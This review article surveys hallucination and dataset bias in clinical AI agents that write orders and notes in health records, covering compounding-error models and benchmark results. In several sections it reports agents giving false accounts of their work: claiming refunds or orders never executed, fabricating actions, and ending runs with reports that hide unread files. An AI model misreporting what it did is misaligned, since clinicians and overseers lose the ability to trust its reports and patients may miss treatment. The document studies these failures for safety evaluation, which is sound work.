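# Hallucination and data bias in clinical AI agents that can act

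## What clinical agents do, and what hallucination and dataset bias are

A clinical AI agent is a language model that carries out health care tasks by operating other software. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated tasks for testing such agents, compares an agent with a language model used alone. A doctor who asks the language model how hospitals treat pneumonia gets a written answer and does the rest. An agent built on the same model can look up the patient's allergies and earlier cultures, calculate a risk score, and queue antibiotic orders for a physician to review and sign.

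Most of this work runs through the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's chart and through which clinicians place orders. Each request that an agent sends to the EHR, or to any other outside program, is a tool call. Some tool calls only read, such as a search for a lab result. Others alter something outside the model, and these are state-changing actions, or writes for short. The main kinds in use or on trial are:

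- notes, in which the agent records an assessment or a treatment plan in the chart
- orders for drugs, laboratory tests, scans and referrals
- refills of prescriptions that a patient already has
- scheduling of appointments and video visits
- prior authorization, the approval that an insurer demands before it pays for a treatment

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on notes and orders, using records derived from real Stanford patients. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests them on prescriptions and appointments, in conversation with a simulated patient.

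Two well-known faults of language models matter for all of these actions. The models sometimes state things that are false, and they carry skews from their training data. Both faults are older than agents, but Halamka and Cerrato point out in *An Expanding Role for Agentic AI in Healthcare* that agents can magnify a model's defects because they turn its outputs into actions.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by its sources. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any misleading medical content that a model generates. The survey *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) stays closer to the usual sense, defining it as content that appears reasonable but is incorrect. The reasonable appearance is a large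 part of the problem, because it can take an expert to spot a hallucination written in correct medical vocabulary.

The simplest form of hallucination is a wrong medical fact. Kim and colleagues reproduce a case in which the model recommends tetracycline for suspected Lyme disease in a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant. Amoxicillin is the safe choice in pregnancy. A doctor could catch this mistake with a reference book, without opening the patient's chart.

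An invented patient detail is harder to catch because it can be found only by checking the chart, which may not mention the detail at all. *CuraView* (2026), a system for detecting hallucinations in clinical documents, gives the example of a summary that adds an appendectomy the patient never had. The chart doesn't state that the patient had no appendectomy, so a checker can notice only that nothing supports the claim. In other cases the chart contradicts the model. Liu and colleagues found that one agent described a patient as not taking a PPI, a class of stomach-acid drug, when the record listed pantoprazole, which is a PPI.

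Unsupported certainty means stating a conclusion with more confidence than the evidence supports. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that receives lab results inconsistent with pneumonia and replies that the patient has pneumonia. There would be little to object to if the model had said that pneumonia was possible but unlikely given the results.

The form of hallucination that matters most for agents is false completion, in which an agent reports doing something it did not do. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer about a $686 refund when the database has no record of it. In health care, Vatanparvar and colleagues found that the weakest models they tested fabricated actions they had never executed. In a less explicit version, reported by Liu and colleagues, agents wrote the correct order into a note but never created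 the order itself, so anyone reading the note would assume the treatment was under way. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) defines the category slightly more broadly, to include an agent that declares a task finished when a mismatch between left and right should have made it stop and ask.

Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that an agent's closing message is a poor guide to what the agent did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of test runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention what was left unread.

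### Dataset bias

Dataset bias is a skew in training data or records that makes a model treat groups of patients differently without clinical reason. It overlaps with hallucination when it leads the model to generate a false statement. Kim and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model evaluates a minority patient with atypical symptoms, generates the claim that people of that background rarely develop the condition, and ignores the symptoms. But a model can also be badly biased without generating anything false, as in the best-known case in medicine.

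Hospitals and insurers in the United States use risk scores to pick patients for care-management programs, which offer people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used scoring algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm, which was not a language model, used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. The health system treated predicted cost as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrollment, and prompted the doctors of those above the 55th to consider it.

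The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year, which Obermeyer and colleagues trace to barriers to access and to patients' dealings with the health system. So a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. In a simulation, closing this health gap raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

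The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the model's prediction target, from cost alone to an index that combined cost with health. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. This is encouraging, but the fix depended on having a single target to change. A language model learns from a huge amount of text, so replacing one column of data would not correct its bias.

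### One request, step by step

A task from Jiang and colleagues shows where both hallucination and dataset bias can occur. A clinician asks the agent to check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, to order replacement potassium. The dosing rule in the instructions is 10 milliequivalents (mEq) of potassium by mouth for every 0.1 mEq per litre below 3.5.

The agent begins with a read request, known as a GET, for this patient's potassium results. It sends the request through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format and interface through which programs read and write health records. Suppose the answer is 3.2. The agent compares this with 3.5, finds the patient 0.3 short, and computes the dose:

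(3.5 − 3.2) ÷ 0.1 × 10 mEq = 30 mEq

It then sends a write request (a POST) with the patient's identifier, the drug's code and the dose. Finally, it tells the clinician what it has done.

Only the POST changes the patient's chart. The final report affects only what the clinician believes. In the benchmark, even the POST has no lasting effect, because the test server acknowledges orders without saving them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) sorts the mistakes an agent can make on tasks like this into eight types, which occur along the loop roughly as follows.

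| Step | Changes the record? | Errors that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Look up potassium | No | Wrong patient; lookup skipped altogether |
| Decide whether it is low | No | Value misquoted; result ignored |
| Compute the dose | No | Dose ten times too high or too low; wrong unit |
| Send the order | Yes | Wrong patient; wrong drug code |
| Report back | No | False completion; value misquoted |

An early error can persist even when every later step is correct. If the agent misquotes 3.2 as 2.3, the same formula gives 120 mEq. The agent then sends a well-formed order for the right patient with the right code, so no one could detect the error from the order alone.

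Ghafouri also grades the faults by the harm they could cause. A tenfold overdose falls in the top tier, which covers permanent harm, life-sustaining intervention and death, while a tenfold underdose falls one tier lower. Omissions can also be top-tier faults, such as leaving out a magnesium replacement when the patient's level is below 1.0 mg/dL. Fixed rules assign these grades, and clinicians have not reviewed them, so the grades are best read as a rough ordering.

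Dataset bias is unlikely to have much effect on this task, because the threshold and the formula are the same for everyone. It could still affect the lookup, since a patient who has had less care has fewer records, and the search may find no recent result. Bias can have more effect on requests that come without a formula, such as whose symptoms justify a referral or who should be seen first. For these, the model has to use its own judgment at the "decide" step, and any bias it learned affects that judgment. Such requests also tend to take more steps. The tasks of Liu and colleagues, which come from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, take 27 tool calls on average.

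### Levels of autonomy

The harm an error does depends on what the agent may do without asking. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) places medical language models on a four-level scale. Systems at the first level only explain, for example by answering "What is an MRI?" Those at the second extract and summarize information, and those at the third make recommendations for a particular patient. The fourth level is for agents under human supervision, and the scale has no level for agents that act alone. The example task for a supervised agent is to assemble earlier results, draft an order and queue it for sign-off.

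Agents that can write to a record differ in how much a clinician does before the write. An agent that drafts produces a note or a proposed order, which a clinician edits and enters. An agent that acts after sign-off prepares the complete action, and the software carries it out once a clinician approves. The clinician then checks the action rather than composing it. An agent that acts alone carries out the action without approval, and people find out afterwards only if they look.

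Most medical agents sit below that last level. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) reports that many work within a predefined set of actions and need explicit human approval for the high-impact ones. The same agent may also have different levels for different actions. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an agent monitors the blood tests of a patient on the anticoagulant warfarin and sends alerts on its own, but needs a person's consent before any change of dose. Halamka and Cerrato describe MIRA, a German research system linked to a hospital's EHR, which has already acted alone in simulations on real patient cases. A pilot in Utah now raises the question of autonomy in prescription renewals for actual patients.

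Sign-off protects patients only as far as the person signing really checks. Halamka and Cerrato warn of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The care-management algorithm provides an early measurement of something close to this. Doctors saw its scores alongside information from each patient's record and had a say in who joined the program. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Random selection from each score band, at the same rates, would have given 18.3%, while selecting the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude from this comparison that the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias.

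### From advice to action

Who first sees the agent's misquoted potassium value depends on what the agent does. If the agent only advises, the doctor who asked sees "120 mEq" before anything has happened and can reject it. If the agent places the order itself, the first person to see the error may be a pharmacist or a nurse, who gets a tidy order without the steps that led to it. If the agent serves patients directly, the first person to see the error may be the patient.

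It is hard for patients to notice when an agent has skipped a safety question. Vatanparvar and colleagues describe two hypothetical agents that receive the same request. The first makes only valid tool calls and books the appointment correctly, but never asks how severe the symptoms are. The second asks before booking, finds a risk of a drug interaction, and moves the patient to an urgent video visit. The first agent's patient got the appointment they wanted, so they have no obvious reason to complain.

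Errors in action also last longer than errors in advice. Bad advice has no effect once a doctor rejects it, whereas a bad order stands until someone cancels it or carries it out. A false chart entry can stand for years. If the patient with the invented appendectomy later came in with abdominal pain, a doctor who trusted the chart would rule out appendicitis. False completion leaves no faulty order to find, so the error lasts until somebody notices that a drug never arrived or a test never took place.

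Whether anyone can undo an action depends on what it was and how much time has passed. Staff can rebook an appointment, and a clinician can cancel a potassium order until the patient swallows the dose. After that, clinicians can only treat the effects. A clinician can amend a note at any time, but the amendment does not undo decisions that other people have already based on the original note.

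## How errors can compound, in theory

Discussions of clinical agents use "compound" in three senses. Errors can add up across the steps of a task, so long tasks go wrong more often than short ones. Hallucination and dataset bias can make each other worse, so some patients face more errors than others. And a false entry that an agent writes in a chart can still have effects after the task ends, because people and software keep reading the chart.

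### Across steps

The simplest model treats a task as a row of steps that all carry the same risk. Let e be the chance of an error at any one step, c the share of errors that some check catches and corrects, and n the number of steps. An uncaught error then occurs at a given step with probability e(1 − c). If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one uncaught error in the whole task is

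P = 1 − (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

PhysicianBench tasks take 27 tool calls on average, so n = 27 is a realistic length. The values of e and c below are illustrative.

| Error rate per step (e) | No checks (c = 0) | Checks catch 80% (c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 42% | 10% |
| 3% | 56% | 15% |

An agent that gets 98% of its steps right would therefore make at least one error in about two tasks out of five. Checks that catch 80% of errors have the same effect as cutting the error rate per step from 2% to 0.4%.

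*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) applies the same formula, without the term for checks, to chains of language models that grade medical text. It treats the results as preliminary until someone calibrates them on real clinical systems. This caution is sensible because all of the formula's assumptions are doubtful.

The most doubtful assumption is that errors are independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running sum. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, so earlier errors made later ones more likely. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for current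 agents than for older ones.

The error rate can also depend on the length of the task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested two open models on the same opening steps, once as a short task and once as the start of a task twice as long. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on those steps in the longer task. Much of the drop came from the longer lists the models had to read. If that carries over to medicine, a long patient chart could raise an agent's error rate from the first step.

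Both findings suggest that the formula understates the risk of long tasks, but other evidence suggests that it overstates the risk. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software subtasks. Based on the models' success on single subtasks, the formula predicts that they would complete 41.4% of the longest chains. They completed 74.4%, excluding two groups of chains that included many no model could pass. Part of the gap arises because the grading did not require every intermediate result to be right. The rest plausibly arises because a model that handles the early parts of a system tends to handle the later parts too, so failures are concentrated in a few runs and more of the other runs finish without any.

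Researchers also disagree about whether agents fail at a constant rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that they might. If so, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the usual data cannot settle the question, because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, and the long tasks that agents complete tend to be the easy ones. The failure rate can therefore appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems about right.

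The formula also counts every error equally, whether it is a clumsy phrase in a note or a tenfold overdose. If only a quarter of errors could affect care, the 42% in the table would fall to about 13%. The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs. On the longest chains that Wan and colleagues kept in their analysis, 77% of the failed runs left the software in the correct state and were wrong only in the final answer, though nearly all of these came from two of the test settings. The clinical equivalent would be a correct order with a faulty report.

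Finally, agents sometimes recover without any outside check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs avoid failure over 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% of runs avoid failure. These inputs are illustrative too, but the results show that the rate of recovery can matter as much as the rate of error.

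Agents do not always act on evidence of their errors. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of general-purpose agent teams. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because all of these runs failed, the percentages do not measure how often agents recover from errors in general.

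### Growth, fading and recovery along a chain

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what happens to false statements as they pass from one model to the next. Two or three language models answered the same prompt in turn, and each saw all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into single claims. They scored the claims against reference facts and with an LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's work, and averaged the results into a hallucination score between 0 and 1.

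In their mathematical model, the score h of each answer depends on the score of the answer before it:

hᵢ = αhᵢ₋₁ + βH + random variation

Here α is the share of the earlier hallucination that carries over, H is the uncertainty in the prompt itself, and β is the weight of that uncertainty. If α is between 0 and 1, a high initial score falls along the chain, but not below βH/(1 − α). Adding models would therefore not remove hallucinations caused by a vague or incomplete prompt. If α is above 1, hallucination grows at every handoff. The paper leaves estimating α to future work, so its evidence is the measured scores.

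Those scores mostly fell. The average dropped from 0.422 in the first answer to 0.272 in the last across 250 chains of three models, and from 0.413 to 0.345 across 250 chains of two. Of the individual false claims, the next model corrected 35.2%, made 19.4% less false, left 21.3% as false as before, and made 7.3% worse. It deleted most of the rest. Errors therefore did sometimes grow, but this was uncommon, and it happened less often at the second handoff than at the first.

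However, factual accuracy in the three-model chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Later models sometimes removed or distorted true claims. In a medical summary, omitting a real allergy could be as dangerous as adding a false one.

The main result also has a confounder. Judging by the scores, GPT-5.3 always went first in these runs and LLaMA-3-70B, which had the lowest hallucination score, always went third, so part of the improvement could come from the choice of final model rather than the chain. But Jamshidi and colleagues also varied the order, and GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it went last, compared with 0.42 when it went first. This suggests that some of the correction was real.

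The researchers also describe runs in which they injected known errors into early answers, and longer chains of five and seven models, but they give no separate results for either. The study therefore measures what happened to the models' own hallucinations, and does not show how far a deliberately planted error would spread.

The prompts covered ten general topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, and involved no patients, charts or orders. This matters because a model can correct a false claim about photosynthesis from what it learned in training, but it has to look at the lab result again to find out that a particular patient's potassium was 3.2 and not 2.3.

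In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a study of financial analysis, each agent received only the previous agent's text, without the source documents. With no verification, 60.7% of hallucinations survived to the end, and checking the finished text lowered this only to 58.4%. The chance of a hallucination escaping rose from 24.6% at the earliest handoff to 89.3% at the last, as checkable figures turned into confident narrative. The formula cannot represent this rise because it uses one value of c for every step. An early check with access to the original data could be far more useful than a final read-through.

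The closest clinical test is in *Toward Vibe Medicine* (2026). The system's developers embedded an early clinical error in each of 30 complex cases, and their team of agents outscored a single model on measures that included stopping the error from spreading. This is limited evidence, because there were only 30 cases and the developers built them themselves.

### Between hallucination and dataset bias

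*Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (2026), a review of 113 publications, treats hallucination and bias as separate categories of failure but notes that the categories overlap. How the two would interact inside a working agent is still largely conjecture, but there are at least three plausible hypotheses.

The agent may make more errors for some groups of patients than for others. Suppose that it errs on 2% of steps for one group and 3% for another, perhaps because the second group's records are patchier. Over 27 steps, the chance of at least one error is 42% for the first group and 56% for the second, a gap of 14 percentage points. Checks that catch 80% of errors for both groups lower those chances to 10% and 15%. The gap shrinks to about 5 points, but the second group's relative risk rises slightly, from about 1.3 times the first group's to almost 1.5 times.

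To confirm this route, researchers would need to give an agent matched tasks for both groups, with known correct answers, and count the errors at each step. If the route is real, the error rate should be higher for one group, and the gap in failed tasks should widen as tasks get longer, within the range of ordinary task lengths. Audits have already measured disparities in single decisions when only the description of the patient changes. Those disparities alone do not show which of two differing decisions was wrong, or whether the difference builds up over steps.

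The agent might also fill gaps in a chart with stereotyped guesses. If a chart does not mention alcohol and the agent has to write a full history, it might write "drinks heavily" for a homeless patient and "no alcohol use" for a lawyer. Both statements are hallucinations, and their content comes from dataset bias. Even if such guesses were right more often than not, the agent would be presenting a group average as a fact about one person.

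Researchers could test this hypothesis by removing one fact from a set of charts, changing only the patient's stated race, sex or circumstances, and recording what the agent writes in the gap. The hypothesis predicts that the invented details will differ by group in the direction of a known stereotype, and that the difference will shrink once the missing fact is restored. It is wrong if the agent invents details at random or leaves the gap blank for every patient.

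Finally, bias can affect which errors reviewers catch. A doctor or an LLM judge may be less likely to question a false statement that fits a stereotype, because it matches what they expect. If the agent makes errors on 2% of steps for two groups, but reviewers catch 80% of errors for the first group and 60% for the second, the chance of at least one uncaught error over 27 steps is 10% for the first and 19% for the second. If the second group also has the 3% error rate, its chance rises to 28%, nearly three times that of the first.

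The same review of agentic health AI uses the Swiss cheese model from accident research. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and harm occurs when the holes line up. If the agent and its reviewer shared a stereotype, the holes would line up for the same patients every time.

Testing this hypothesis would require an experiment with planted errors. Reviewers would see the same false statement in charts that differ only in whether the statement fits a stereotype about the patient. If reviewers caught the error less often when it fit the stereotype, that would support the hypothesis. The experiment would also need charts without errors, because reviewers might raise fewer objections of any kind for some patients.

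### Over time, through the record

If an agent drafts a note with a false statement in it, the clinician who asked for the note might remember that an agent wrote it, but a doctor in another department who reads the chart two years later sees only an entry in the medical history. That doctor may copy the false statement into a referral, and the next hospital may copy it from there. One of the reported incidents in real care involved a false diabetes entry.

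The same problem is worse for agents that read the chart. On the day an agent writes the invented appendectomy into a note, a checker that compares notes with the chart has some chance of catching it. By the next visit, the chart itself lists the appendectomy. An agent's note that repeats it now matches the chart, so the same checker will approve it, even though no one has confirmed that the operation happened.

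*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested part of this process on 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database that predates language-model documentation. One model rewrote a passage in each record in two versions. Both kept the original meaning, but the second added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the record, worded as a possibility. Another model then read each version and wrote the account of the hospital stay that goes into a discharge summary. Because the two versions differed only in the added diagnosis, comparing them isolates its effect.

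The main reading model repeated the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The models nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and turned it into a confirmed one in at most 0.6% of cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment covered only one round of reading and writing, so it did not test whether a "possible" diagnosis becomes a "known" one after five or ten rounds.

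Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the planted diagnoses. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 had carried over, and five of the seven seemed likely to prompt unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The sample is small, but it shows why a rate of 16% or 25% matters even when the wording is cautious.

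Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci also added AI-written summaries to the records without planting any errors. When these made up half of a record, another model rated the accuracy of the resulting discharge text 0.47 points lower, on a five-point scale, than when the added text was copied from human notes. This effect was modest, about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model. AI rewording of human notes did no measurable harm, so the lower rating came from the summaries' content rather than their style.

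Errors can also compound more slowly, through training. Developers train medical models on hospital records, and if those records contain the output of earlier models, new models will learn from it. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) simulated an extreme version of this in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a model on real clinical data and had it generate synthetic records. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on those records alone, and repeated the cycle for four generations.

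The output became steadily more uniform. In text generated after training on 216,307 chest X-ray reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports. Among reports that a separate model wrote from real X-ray images, the share that gave "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. To bring generated discharge summaries to an acceptable standard, two physicians had to rewrite 57% of the text in the first generation and about 88% in the third and fourth.

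The loop also amplified dataset bias. In synthetic chest X-rays, the share of male patients grew from 53% to 70% over four generations, because the image model exaggerated a small male majority each time it was trained on its own output. Clinical decisions could produce a similar loop without any false statement. If an agent orders fewer tests for one group, that group's records will contain fewer diagnoses, and a model trained on them may rate the group as healthier and in need of fewer tests.

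Real hospitals are unlikely to deteriorate as fast as the simulation did, because clinicians will keep adding their own observations. He and colleagues tested that case by mixing real data back into each generation. The text model's perplexity on genuine clinical notes, a measure of how badly it predicts them, reached 211.5 with no real data but was 8.2 with 25% real data. However, the vocabulary was still very small at 25%, and 75% real data gave the most consistent protection. With 50% real data, the male share of the images returned to 52.6%. Generating more synthetic data did not help, and the male share reached 74.2%.

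Both the mixing and any later clean-up depend on knowing which entries a model wrote. He and colleagues therefore recommend permanently labelling AI-generated content in the health record, so that future readers and developers choosing training data could see which entries to verify.

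## Error rates of agents in simulated health records

Researchers measure how often clinical agents make errors by running them in test copies of a health record, where a bad order cannot reach a patient. The error rates depend heavily on the task. In August 2026, two of the newest models tested this way, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered about three-quarters of chart-review questions correctly. The best model tested in May 2026 completed fewer than half of a set of longer tasks that also required orders and notes.

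### Short tasks in MedAgentBench

Jiang and colleagues released MedAgentBench in January 2025 with 100 tasks, and the best model completed 72% of them. They later expanded the benchmark to 300 tasks. Physicians wrote the tasks, most of which are as simple as looking up one lab value or placing one order. The benchmark is meant for agents that act, but Ghafouri notes that only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order.

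Jiang and colleagues chose not to carry out the agents' orders because restarting the test server takes about 90 seconds. Instead, the software checks only that an order is in a readable format, then reports success to the agent and grades the order against a set of rules. An agent can therefore receive confirmation of an order that a real record system would refuse. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found such orders when they sent agents' requests to the server themselves.

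Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a later, revised setup in which GPT-4.1 completed 91% of these tasks using a new prompt, worked examples, a memory and simpler tools. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so some of the early failures probably came from awkward tools rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

Kameron Black, one of the benchmark's creators, says in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* that before anyone uses these agents, "we need to know how often and what type of errors are made". A single pass rate measures only how often the agent fails. To learn what types of errors it makes, researchers need to use longer tasks and examine the results of the agent's actions more closely.

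### Longer tasks in PhysicianBench

PhysicianBench, which Liu and colleagues released in May 2026, turns 100 real consultations into instructions for an agent. Each task has its own server, loaded with altered, de-identified versions of real records. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks, which cover 21 specialties. The agent has 14 tools and up to 100 turns, and its orders enter the test record.

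Afterwards, graders assess the agent's work against a total of 670 checkpoints. Some checkpoints use code to search the record for a particular order, such as a statin within the right dose range. Others compare a number in the agent's note with one computed from the chart. An LLM judge grades reasoning and documentation against a written rubric, though LLM judges also miss some kinds of errors.

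An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and tasks average 6.7 checkpoints. An agent that passed 89% of checkpoints, with failures spread at random, would therefore complete only about 46% of tasks. GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models tested, completed 46.3%.

| Model | Completed in one try | Completed in all three tries | Expected for all three if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
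| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 1% |

The last column assumes that every task is equally hard and that attempts are independent. Under those assumptions, GPT-5.5 would complete about 10% of tasks (0.463³) all three times and 85% at least once. It actually completed 28% all three times and about 57% at least once, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It completed some tasks reliably, failed about 43% every time, and was inconsistent on the rest.

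This means that a hospital could in principle find the dependable tasks by testing and give the agent only those, but also that running the agent again would not fix many of the failures. The type of task is only a rough guide to which tasks will fail. GPT-5.5 completed 54.9% of diagnostic workups and risk assessments, and 40.7% of treatment plans.

GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and newer models may well do better.

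### What the failed checkpoints were

Averaged over the 12 models, 50% of the failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning, 19% tested orders and other actions, 18% tested documentation and 12% tested data retrieval. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck. These percentages are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they don't account for how many checkpoints tested each skill. In the example task on the project website, three of the six checkpoints test reasoning, and each of the other skills has one. If most tasks have a similar mix, about half of the failures would be in reasoning even if all checkpoints were equally hard.

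Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 in detail and found that most reasoning failures were incomplete answers. The agent had broadly the right idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Both models rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. The most common action failure was writing an order into the note but never placing it.

A failed task is therefore often an omission rather than a harmful act, and GPT-5.5's 54% failure rate does not measure the share of patients who would get the wrong treatment. Omissions can still harm patients, since a referral that exists only in a note may never lead to an appointment.

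Some failures were hallucinations in the strict sense, such as Opus 4.6's false statement about the patient's PPI. GPT-5.5 more often reported the data as recorded, and it made more tool calls than Opus 4.6, averaging 42 per task compared with 25. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra searching kept its statements closer to the record. The additional steps seem to have reduced the risk of error here, although the simple formula for compounding assumes that every step adds risk.

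One run of Opus 4.6 contained both an omission and a potentially harmful recommendation. The patient was a 69-year-old woman whose long-term use of steroid eye drops and opioids had caused secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands make too little cortisol because they no longer get the right hormonal signals. The agent retrieved her diagnoses, drugs and lab results, found a high level of the hormone renin, and wrongly concluded that she had primary adrenal insufficiency, in which the glands themselves fail.

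It then recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces a hormone that patients with the secondary form still make. The drug can raise blood pressure and lower potassium, and this patient already had hypertension. The plan also called for an urgent cardiology referral, but the agent never ordered it. The final document repeated the wrong diagnosis. Although the agent made only one mistake of interpretation, it failed four of the six checkpoints.

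### Missed referrals

Failing to refer a patient who needs a specialist is the omission with the clearest potential for harm. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *GPAgentBench-2K*, using 2,428 cases from real visits to general practitioners. A language model plays the patient, who may be impatient, forgetful or confused. The agent has up to ten turns to ask questions, examine the patient and order tests, and must then either diagnose and treat the patient or refer them. The researchers tested 16 models on 485 of the cases, including 201 in which the patient needed a referral.

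Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 70.0%, but missed 67.2% of necessary referrals. GPT-5.4 missed 51.2%. Kimi K2.6 missed 40.3% but failed to treat 71.8% of the patients a general practitioner could have managed.

These figures suggest that the models were barely able to distinguish patients who needed a specialist from those who did not. Opus 4.7 referred about 33% of the patients who needed one and up to 28% of those who did not. An agent that never referred anyone would have chosen correctly in 58.6% of cases, and only one of the 16 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better, at 60.2%.

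The benchmark itself may explain some of the errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that referral norms differ between institutions, and a model isn't told which conditions the doctors in a given network treat themselves. However, two senior physicians had checked that each referral was clinically necessary, so differing norms are unlikely to explain all of the errors.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of actions open to the agent. In the simplest version, the agent received all the evidence at the start and only had to diagnose and treat. Diagnostic accuracy was as much as 21 percentage points lower in the full version, which had six actions. The largest average drop from adding a single action was 7.0 points, when the agent had to choose the tests. The researchers attribute the decline to the larger number of possible actions. A simpler explanation is that the agent sometimes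 misses evidence when it has to gather it itself.

*ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had seven models act as the attending physician throughout real hospital admissions. It scored their decisions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and wrong decisions. The best model reached 0.31, and models identified discharge diagnoses far more reliably than they chose treatments and procedures.

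### Administrative tasks

A mistake in a prior authorization can delay treatment, though administrative errors rarely injure anyone directly. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 135 tasks, written with the help of health care administrators, in imitations of an EHR, two insurers' websites and a fax system. The agents had to obtain prior authorizations, handle denied insurance claims and process orders for medical equipment. In the main experiments, they saw only screenshots and worked by clicking and typing, as staff would.

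The best agent was Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's tools for operating a computer. It completed 36.3% of tasks overall, ranging from 73.3% of equipment orders to 25.0% of denied claims. The same model completed about 15% through the researchers' generic interface. Error rates therefore depend on the whole system, including its tools, so a hospital cannot assume that a model's published score will hold in its own software.

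Agents did much better on single steps than on whole tasks. GPT-5.4, also with its developer's own tools, passed 82.8% of the subtasks but completed only about 27% of the tasks, because one failed subtask is enough to fail a task. With an average of 12.6 subtasks per task, randomly scattered failures would leave about 9% of tasks complete. The actual rate was higher partly because tasks differed in length and partly because failures were concentrated in some of the tasks, as in PhysicianBench.

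Bedi and colleagues read the failed runs and found three recurring problems. Agents rarely went back to the EHR when a later form called for information they had not collected. They avoided downloading and uploading files, even when the task depended on it. They also lost details from earlier screens, such as diagnosis codes, because they had not saved them in the notepad provided, and they often ran out of steps before looking them up again.

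### Chart reviews by newer models

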